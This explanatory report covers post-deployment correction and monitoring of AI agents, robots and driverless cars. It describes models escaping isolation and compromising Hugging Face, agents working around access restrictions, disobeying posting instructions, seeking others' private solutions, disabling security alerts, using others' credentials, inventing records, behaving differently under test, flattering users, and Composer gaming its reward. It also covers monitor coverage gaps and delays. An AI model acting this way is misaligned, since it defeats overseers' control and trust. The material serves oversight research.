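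Many corrections come as examples without any reward, and self-distillation is a way to use them. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) uses the same model as teacher and student, but only the teacher has a worked example in its prompt. The student writes an answer, and training moves its word probabilities at each point in that answer towards the teacher's. The student learns from the example but stays within its own way of answering. When one model learned three skills in sequence, this method preserved the earlier ones much better than supervised fine-tuning. It depends on the teacher's ability to use the example, and small models gained little or nothing.

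Staying close to the old model is less helpful when the old behaviour is the error. If a model almost never produces the right answer, reinforcement learning has hardly any successes to reward. F4R had this problem, as reinforcement learning without the preceding simulated demonstrations raised success under the failure conditions only from 26% to 33%.

### Rounds, tasks and tests of old skills

F4R went through two or three rounds of correction, and EqC went through two to five before the cups. The longest sequences in the other two robot studies had ten tasks. A robot updated weekly would go through 52 updates in a year. If each update reduced the success rate on an old task by 1% of its current value, about 90% of the original rate would remain after ten updates and 59% after 52. Twenty trials after each round are too few to detect a 1% loss.

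In these experiments, the learning method is also given the boundaries between tasks. Du and colleagues choose a new replay sample at each boundary, and Fang and colleagues generate runs from a list of old instructions. In operation, a warehouse may introduce new packaging over several months while the robot still handles the old kind, and nobody then marks when the old data need protection.

Testing every earlier skill takes many trials. Fang and colleagues' procedure requires 55 task tests for a sequence of ten tasks, or 2,750 trials at 50 per test, which is practical in a simulator. On the real robot, the five sandwich tasks needed 15 tests and 300 trials for each training method. EqC's forgetting experiment followed two tasks, and F4R's retention test covered the two tasks it was improving. Neither covered the many other skills such models acquire in pretraining.

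### Updates through memory, prompts and tools

A system can also improve while its weights stay the same. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, the 18 recordings of their robot folding a garment. Astra wrote a program to control the arms, watched the results of its attempts, revised the program and saved useful parts as reusable skills. It practised the whole task until nearly every attempt succeeded, and then practised taking over halfway through a fold.

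The researchers then used Astra in place of the human expert. Astra carried out six rescues after alarms, and the researchers trained the robot's own model on these and the original recordings. Its success rate without help rose from 30% to 100% in 20 trials. Training on six human rescues had raised the same starting model's rate to only 45%. The researchers did only one training run of each kind, so chance may explain part of the gap, and Astra had to practice on the real robot beforehand. Still, the experiment shows how a correction first stored as code can later be trained into the model's weights.

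Yu and colleagues describe ASPIRE, which corrects a robot's errors entirely in code. It diagnoses failures and repairs the program that controls the robot. If a solution passes a check, ASPIRE adds it to a skill library. Developers can read the program before releasing it and remove any skill that causes trouble.

Rewriting stored text can also cause regressions. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Qizheng Zhang and colleagues describe a language model that worked on everyday tasks in simulated apps and repeatedly rewrote its own notes. When the notes had grown to about 18,000 tokens, accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes. To prevent this, the researchers store the advice as separate items and edit only the ones that need it.

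Notes can also preserve mistakes, and a bad note can affect the next task without any training. Zidi Xiong and colleagues found in 2025 that when a new task resembles a stored one, an agent tends to repeat what it did before, including its errors. Agents did better when the system checked records before storing them and deleted those that had proved unhelpful.

Changes that each improve a prompt may not work well together. Developers might instruct the agent that invented a sales figure for shop C to repeat any query that returns nothing and, after a different failure, never to report an incomplete table. If shop C was closed in March, the two instructions together could keep the agent querying forever. Developers therefore have to test the combined instructions on old cases as well as the one that led to the latest change.

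### Experience that weakens safe behaviour

Learning from success can teach a system to take fewer precautions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao and colleagues tested agents that improve through their own experience. A coding agent refused nearly all harmful requests at first, but only about half after it began to use a memory of earlier tasks. A customer service agent whose records linked refunds with high ratings began to offer refunds that customers had not asked for.

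Changes to the weights can have the same effect. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions made them comply with more harmful requests. The training examples consisted almost entirely of requests that the model should fulfil.

A test set that contains only tasks to complete cannot detect this kind of regression, and an agent that stops refusing may even score higher on it. Developers also need test cases in which the right action is to refuse, ask for permission or stop. For a robot, these could include a person's hand inside the workspace or a load too heavy to lift.

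## What developers report from watching AI agents and assistants in use

Companies that run AI agents every day collect far more traces than any experiment, but they seldom know which traces contain an error. They mostly publish counts of alarms and accounts of single cases. OpenAI has published several such accounts about the agents its staff use. These agents work on the company's internal systems, where they can read the code behind some of their own safeguards and, in some cases, try to change it.

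### Five months of internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that uses its language model GPT-5.4 Thinking to check its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor reads the whole conversation, including the agent's instructions, chain of thought, tool calls and their results. It rates the severity of anything suspicious and passes those cases to people. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic, and the rest came mainly from custom or local setups.

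The monitor read each trace within 30 minutes of the end of the session, so if an agent went wrong in the first minute of a six-hour session, the alert could come more than six hours later. OpenAI said faster reviews would make the system more useful for security and might eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of traces. About 1,000 conversations raised an alert of moderate severity. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, there was about one moderate alert per 20,000 traces. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, and the count leaves out whatever the monitor missed, so this isn't the rate at which agents misbehaved in ordinary work.

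To check for misses, OpenAI compared the monitor's alerts with problems that employees had reported. The monitor had flagged every reported problem and had also found others. But employees report what they notice, such as a deleted file or an ignored instruction, and a monitor is likely to notice those too. If the reports were instead a random sample of all problems, 30 without a miss would be good evidence of a detection rate of at least 90%. The comparison could have exposed a poor monitor, but it is weak evidence of how well the monitor detects problems that are hard for anyone to see. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure the miss rate on real traffic with confidence. In a separate test, in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, the monitor made no mistakes, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

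In one of the cases, an agent received an "access denied" error, tried several ways around it, and finally switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that the wording of the developer's instructions had encouraged the attempts to get around the error, and rewrote the instructions. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

### Four stages of review

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a larger system. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving a user or acting without permission. According to Diario TI, the system covers training, evaluations and internal use, and a modified version covers some use by customers. Each stage uses more computation than the one before, on fewer cases:

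1. Small classifiers read the model's internal activations. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of many false alarms.
2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for incidents that need intervention, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
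4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the trace with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before it decides whether to alert a person.

The fourth stage uses evidence that the agent did not write. If an agent reports that it worked offline, the trace may not contradict this, but a network log can show that it connected.

NDTV Profit reports that traffic from reinforcement learning runs of the most capable models and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the classifiers and goes straight to the language model. The language model reviews this traffic each time the agent finishes a turn and hands control back, and each time the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

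High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the affected work automatically. But false alarms limit how often OpenAI can call on people. According to Diario TI, only alerts from training the most capable models can wake somebody at any hour. Alerts from other traffic reach people during office hours, and OpenAI has turned off these alerts for internal Codex use. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

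The choice of language model also matters. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors based on the related models Terra and Luna, though OpenAI attributes part of the difference to a prompt it had tuned for Sol. It did not publish detection rates.

### Why OpenAI also reviews traffic without an alarm

OpenAI is still evaluating whether the activation classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. It therefore also sends the language model a random 5% of the traffic that the classifiers do not flag, to estimate how much they miss.

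Suppose the classifiers flag 50,000 of a million traces, and the later stages confirm 300 real problems among them. The later stages also review 47,500 of the other 950,000 traces and find ten problems. That is a twentieth of the unflagged traces, so the unflagged traces probably contain about 200 problems in all. The classifiers would then have caught 300 of 500 problems, a detection rate of 60%. Because this estimate relies on only ten problems found in the unflagged traces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 76%.

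The estimate counts only problems that the later stages detect. If both the classifiers and the language model miss a problem, the calculation leaves it out and the detection rate looks better than it is. The sample also offers little protection against rare disasters, because a single dangerous trace that the classifiers miss has only a 5% chance of being checked again.

### An incident, a replay and a live case

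In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they escaped and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Diario TI, the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running in these evaluations.

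| Case | Monitors | First alert | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July incident | Not running | None from these monitors | None prompted by them |
| Replay of the July behaviour | Running on a reconstruction | About 30 minutes after the escape | None, since it was a simulation |
| September training run | Running live | Within 15 minutes | A person began reviewing three minutes later |

The July incident shows a gap in coverage but is not evidence of how good the monitors were. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the company's production guardrails would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had a suitable monitor but had not connected it to its evaluations of dangerous abilities.

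In the replay, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to interrupt them. But OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this incident, so the replay is close to testing a fix on the case that prompted it. The replay also did not test whether a person would have received the alert and acted on it. If alerts from evaluations wait for office hours, an escape on a Friday evening could continue for about 60 hours before anyone responded, unless the system paused the agents automatically.

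The September case is better evidence because the monitors had to detect new behaviour as it happened. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors did not prevent the breach, but they detected it quickly. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most capable models while it strengthened the isolation. This is still only one case, and OpenAI can report only the breaches it has noticed, so the published record cannot show how many went undetected.

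METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested an earlier version of the monitoring for three weeks in July and August. They found several weaknesses and, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, estimated that the system could review only 75 to 94% of the internal traffic of agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. This does not necessarily contradict the 99.9% figure from March, because the two cover different traffic at different times. Even a good monitor cannot catch problems in traffic it does not review. If it detects 90% of the problems in the traffic it reviews, and problems are equally common in the rest, it catches between 68 and 85% of the total. OpenAI says that it has fixed most of the weaknesses, but METR has not checked the fixes, and the exercise did not cover the expanded system.

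### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

When a training run triggers the monitors, OpenAI does not lower the model's reward or remove the example from training, to avoid teaching the model to hide misconduct from its written reasoning. But an example in which the model broke a rule and earned a high reward may still teach it to break the rule, so OpenAI has to correct that behaviour separately, for example with a better reward or a more secure environment. OpenAI also reports that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals, which makes the language model's review less dependable.

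OpenAI gives customers a more limited version of the monitor. It covers agents that use tools and run on models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber capability. It can pause a conversation and alert the customer's security team, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers, and privacy commitments can restrict what it reads. OpenAI's customer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, cautions that a flag means only that somebody should look at the agent's actions, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

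### What use reveals that fixed tests miss

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that the company's usual evaluations had not captured. Earlier models generally stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, OpenAI staff told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which asks participants to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission and could pause the model, but other participants had already seen the idea. Six later record submissions cite it.

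In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Its monitor for this model therefore follows the whole trace as it develops. When the monitor detects a possible problem, it pauses the session and lets the user decide whether to continue.

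OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model further. The model had been forgetting instructions during long tasks, and training it to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. When staff reran a small set of the old situations with the new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity, but one was a command that would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop on its machine. It failed only because it timed out, so its low rating should not count in the safeguards' favor.

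OpenAI restored limited access after these changes and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later. The model's behaviour varies from run to run, so the replay may not have reproduced every original failure.

In a post of 3 December 2026, OpenAI explained that it does not rely on fixed evaluations alone because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. The company found that models which often reasoned about how they would be judged in a test respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so the tests could still be used to rank models, even though they gave inaccurate estimates of how often each would misbehave.

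Agents in use also misunderstand instructions in ways a test designer might not think of. A user told an agent not to send messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security alerts and turned them off. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for publishing such cases, starting with six from the previous six months. OpenAI investigates the cases and writes the reports itself, so the number of reports does not measure how often agents misbehave.

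Comparing models on live traffic is difficult because the users and tasks keep changing. OpenAI therefore also takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point, which makes the comparison fairer. When an agent calls a tool, another language model simulates the reply using recorded calls and a copy of the code. Inconsistencies in these replies can reveal to the agent that the situation is artificial.

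OpenAI uses other agents to search for failures that are too rare to turn up in ordinary use or too harmful to wait for. These agents vary tasks and environments to find misbehaviour. They have found models that used other people's credentials or replaced lost records with invented ones without telling the user. Such searches show that a failure is possible but not how common it is in practice.

### How people supervise agents

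Users also act as monitors, because they can interrupt an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how users do this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain and colleagues, 2026). The study used records from its coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. One turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes in October 2025, and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so more capable models were probably not the only cause. A monitor that reads a trace only at the end of a turn would have to wait that long, which is a good reason for OpenAI's move to checks at fixed intervals.

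New users let Claude Code work without approving each action in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble. This is plausible, although experienced users may also give the agent different work. Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it.

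In the sample from other companies' agents, Claude estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls and that 0.8% of actions, or 8,000 per million, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Both figures are rough because Claude had to infer them from limited context.

An interruption is weak evidence of an error. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, but they also interrupted because the agent was slow or they wanted to continue on their own. The records do not show which actions users would have stopped if they had noticed them.

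### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users also rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings to train an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

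OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and this time it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made other changes, involving memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose honest criticism of a business plan scores 1 on the main signal and 0.4 in users' ratings, while flattery scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, criticism scores 1 − 0.6w in total and flattery scores 0.6 + 0.3w. Criticism scores higher as long as w is below about 44%, so a weight of 20% would be harmless, but at 50% training would favour flattery.

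Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's release tests measured. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

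The A/B test could hardly have settled the question, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to give answers users liked. The testers' judgement was vaguer but more independent of the training.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A rollback is quick because the old version already exists and its behaviour is known. But it also removes any improvements the update had made, and it cannot reverse decisions that people made on the model's advice.

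OpenAI said it would treat such behavioural problems as a reason to block a release even when the measurements look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users opt in to trying new versions early.

User reactions can instead serve as alarms. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, uses a reasoning model to read how people respond in real conversations, and to find and diagnose mistakes that nobody has thought to test for. A user who writes "that's not what I asked for" provides some of the missing ground truth. This should work better for errors that annoy people than for flattery, since a user who enjoys being flattered has little reason to object.

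### Products that keep training on their users

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, frequently uses user reactions to retrain Tab, its model that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company releases a version, records which suggestions users accept, trains on these records and releases the next version. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The model was handling more than 400 million requests a day, so even a short period produced plenty of data.

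The company illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If a user accepts a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. This is good evidence of fewer unwanted interruptions, but acceptance is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because a programmer can accept a bug without noticing it.

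In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Cursor extends the method to its coding agent, Composer, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The company tests each version for regressions before release. In an A/B test comparing versions, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, and the company reporting them sells the product.

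Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make faulty calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor corrected this by counting the faulty calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask users for clarification instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. A clarifying question is often the right response, so no single conversation would have looked suspicious. Cursor noticed the problem because the share of conversations with edits was falling, and it changed the reward.

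Both problems affected the agent's behavior within a session, where Cursor could measure them quickly. Bugs that surface weeks later are harder to correct this way. At one version every five hours, about 140 newer versions could follow before a bug is found a month later.

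## Road vehicles: fleet records and a repair under investigation

Passengers, police and bystanders can see the errors driverless taxis make, and regulators can require operators to report what happened. Outsiders therefore depend less on the company for information than they do with software agents. However, most of the public record consists of crashes, and a car can make a dangerous error without hitting anything.

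### Crash and takeover reports

The main US crash record comes from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021. Operators must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Waymo describes the threshold as any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. A June 2025 amendment gave operators five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. When it opened an investigation, NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo had told it about the crash on the day of the crash and filed the required report on 28 January. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

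Because the threshold is low, many of the reported crashes are trivial. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 reported crashes involving Waymo cars in six months. Waymo says that, excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph in 41% of its reported crashes.

The order does not collect mileage, so the counts alone cannot show whether the cars are becoming safer. California's crash dashboard has the same weakness. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that it listed 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in 2026 up to 19 November, 536 of them involving Waymo cars. Much of that share reflects how much Waymo drives. In Los Angeles, accidents involving its cars tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but its crash rate per million miles is falling,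 according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Companies testing autonomous cars in California have reported their mileage and disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year. A disengagement is counted when the system switches off because of a failure or the test driver takes over for safety. Miles per disengagement is a poor measure of safety because it depends heavily on the drivers' instructions. Suppose two companies test identical cars. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so 50 times in 100,000 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait until the last moment, and they take over five times over the same distance. The second company scores ten times better on this measure, although its tests are more dangerous.

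A company can also improve its figure by testing on easier roads, and errors that the driver overlooks are not counted. The reports do not cover commercial driverless rides, in which nobody is at the wheel to take over. In an uncertain situation, a driverless car may instead send a question to a remote worker and continue to drive itself.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison of crashes per mile. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had driven about 50 million of those miles in the previous three months.

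| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates correspond to about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 predicted from the benchmark, and about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 predicted.

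Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it files under the federal order, regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out cases in which nothing touched its car or the car was properly parked, because police records would not count such a car as a vehicle in the crash either. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road. Waymo then weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some parts of a city have much higher crash rates than others.

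For injury crashes, Waymo also adjusts the human rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of these crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries are not adjusted this way, so underreporting adjustments cannot explain the large differences in those categories.

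Critics cited by Infobae object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Their objection is a good reason not to conclude that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. It is less relevant to whether roads become safer when a Waymo taxi replaces an average driver. Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes at intersections, against a predicted 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against a predicted 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of its injury crashes, and the published totals do not separate those in which another driver hit the taxi from behind.

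A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of the US car insurers, also found a large reduction in injury crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the July 2026 study covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, although its overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher.

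Deaths are too rare for such a comparison. By the 3/n rule, even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would be consistent with a rate as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the average for all US driving. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has had some of its most persistent problems.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that safety dashboards like Waymo's can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers current data collection too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously, even though his institute's study favours Waymo.

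### Monitoring duties in the UN rules

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates possible defects afterwards. Countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations instead require an authority to approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant human supervision. To get approval, the manufacturer must have processes to monitor vehicles in use for safety-relevant incidents, deal with safety gaps that appear after registration, and update the vehicles. It must also report critical incidents to the approval authority.

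A broader regulation for automated driving systems, including driverless taxis, passed the responsible UN working party in January 2026 and went forward for a vote by the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in June. It builds on UN guidelines that call for quick reports of serious events and periodic reports on the whole fleet's performance. The periodic reports are meant to test whether the safety claims made at approval hold up on the road. Such reporting covers more than crashes, because an event can be dangerous without a collision, but it still relies on the manufacturer to notice events and classify them correctly.

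### An update that made cars pass school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars usually stopped at first, but after a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, some drove on while children were still getting on or off.

Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed that December. Its software already had a feature that kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release,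 so the fault was a regression, and a test of either part alone could have missed it.

Waymo's field monitoring detected what the company later identified as the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a citation. The same day, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. The local station WXIA-TV broadcast a video of a Waymo car going around a bus that month, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

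NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta case. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident and no crashes, but investigators thought it very likely that there had been other incidents, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

In a letter of 20 November, the Austin Independent School District in Texas told Waymo that it had documented 19 illegal passes of its buses since the school year began. In one, the taxi passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district had direct evidence because its buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm. Atlanta's public schools counted six cases. Videos obtained by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution show a Waymo car crossing a double yellow line in at least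 three of them (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025).

The federal crash order did not require Waymo to report these passes, since the cars had hit nothing, so NHTSA had to request the details separately. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA demanded video even of incidents that were "not reportable" under the order, and asked Waymo how it had first learned of each one. It also asked how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. That number is needed to calculate what share of encounters ended in an illegal pass, since 20 illegal passes in 200 encounters would indicate a much worse fault than 20 in 20,000.

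Waymo and outsiders both noticed the problem. Waymo's engineers had their own records and found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. A television report prompted the federal investigation, and the bus cameras gave the public and the regulator a record of what happened that was independent of Waymo.

### The fix and what it left unrepaired

On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule. After testing it, the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus, and it includes other changes to how the cars behave around buses. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on 2 December, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. In the filing of 10 December,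 Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles covered by the recall had the defect. All of them had received the repair by then, so the recall required no workshop visits.

A fleet that shares its software spreads both faults and repairs quickly. The August release put the same misjudgement about school buses into thousands of cars, whereas one human driver's misunderstanding of the rule does not spread to other drivers. The November release reached all of those cars within 12 days.

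Installing an update in a few cars first limits the damage but may not reveal a rare fault. Waymo linked the flaw to 12 citations dated between 25 September and 14 November. If only 5% of the cars had been running the August release, the expected number of citations over those seven weeks would have been 0.6, with a 55% chance of none. A developer running such a trial would have to look for illegal passes in the cars' own recordings, or stage encounters with buses before release, instead of waiting for complaints.

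The dates and totals also suggest that the August release was not the only cause. Atlanta's six cases began in May 2025, three months before that release. Austin's schools alone counted 20 citations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), while Waymo attributed only 12 to the flaw. Either the remaining cases had other causes or Waymo had not yet linked them to the flaw.

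The timing of the first failures after the repair is less clear. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district counted five incidents in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates. Some of the cars involved may not have had the new version yet, because the installation took until 17 November. The district's 20th citation is clearer evidence, because the district's spokesman said it came after the repair.

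The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on 24 November whether it would do so. The district said that Waymo refused. In the flood case, by contrast, Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the incident while it worked on a repair. One argument for continuing to drive is that passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who have more injury crashes according to Waymo's figures. But the district had asked for a pause of about eight hours a day to address a specific danger to children, and an average over all driving is weak evidence about that danger.

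### When the remote worker is wrong

On 12 January 2026, nearly two months after Waymo completed the repair, a taxi with no passengers stopped for a school bus in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes what followed in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

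The taxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the worker answered no, and the taxi drove past the bus. Four human drivers had already passed the bus while the taxi waited, and a fifth followed the taxi.

This failure had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. The car waited and asked for help, but a person gave the wrong answer, so further training of the driving software might not have prevented it. Waymo could instead train its remote workers better, show them clearer images, or have the car keep waiting when its cameras detect flashing red lights. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March. It was also investigating similar incidents, including one two days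 later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's cars by saying that the November updates had made them better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, since the five human drivers show that people break this rule too. But testing the claim requires knowing how often each group encountered school buses and how often it passed them illegally, and a count of citations doesn't include the number of encounters.

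### The federal query

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had updated every car. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) adds that the regulator wants to identify the causes of these later incidents. The causes could include a fault that the update left in place, a new fault, or more wrong answers from remote workers.

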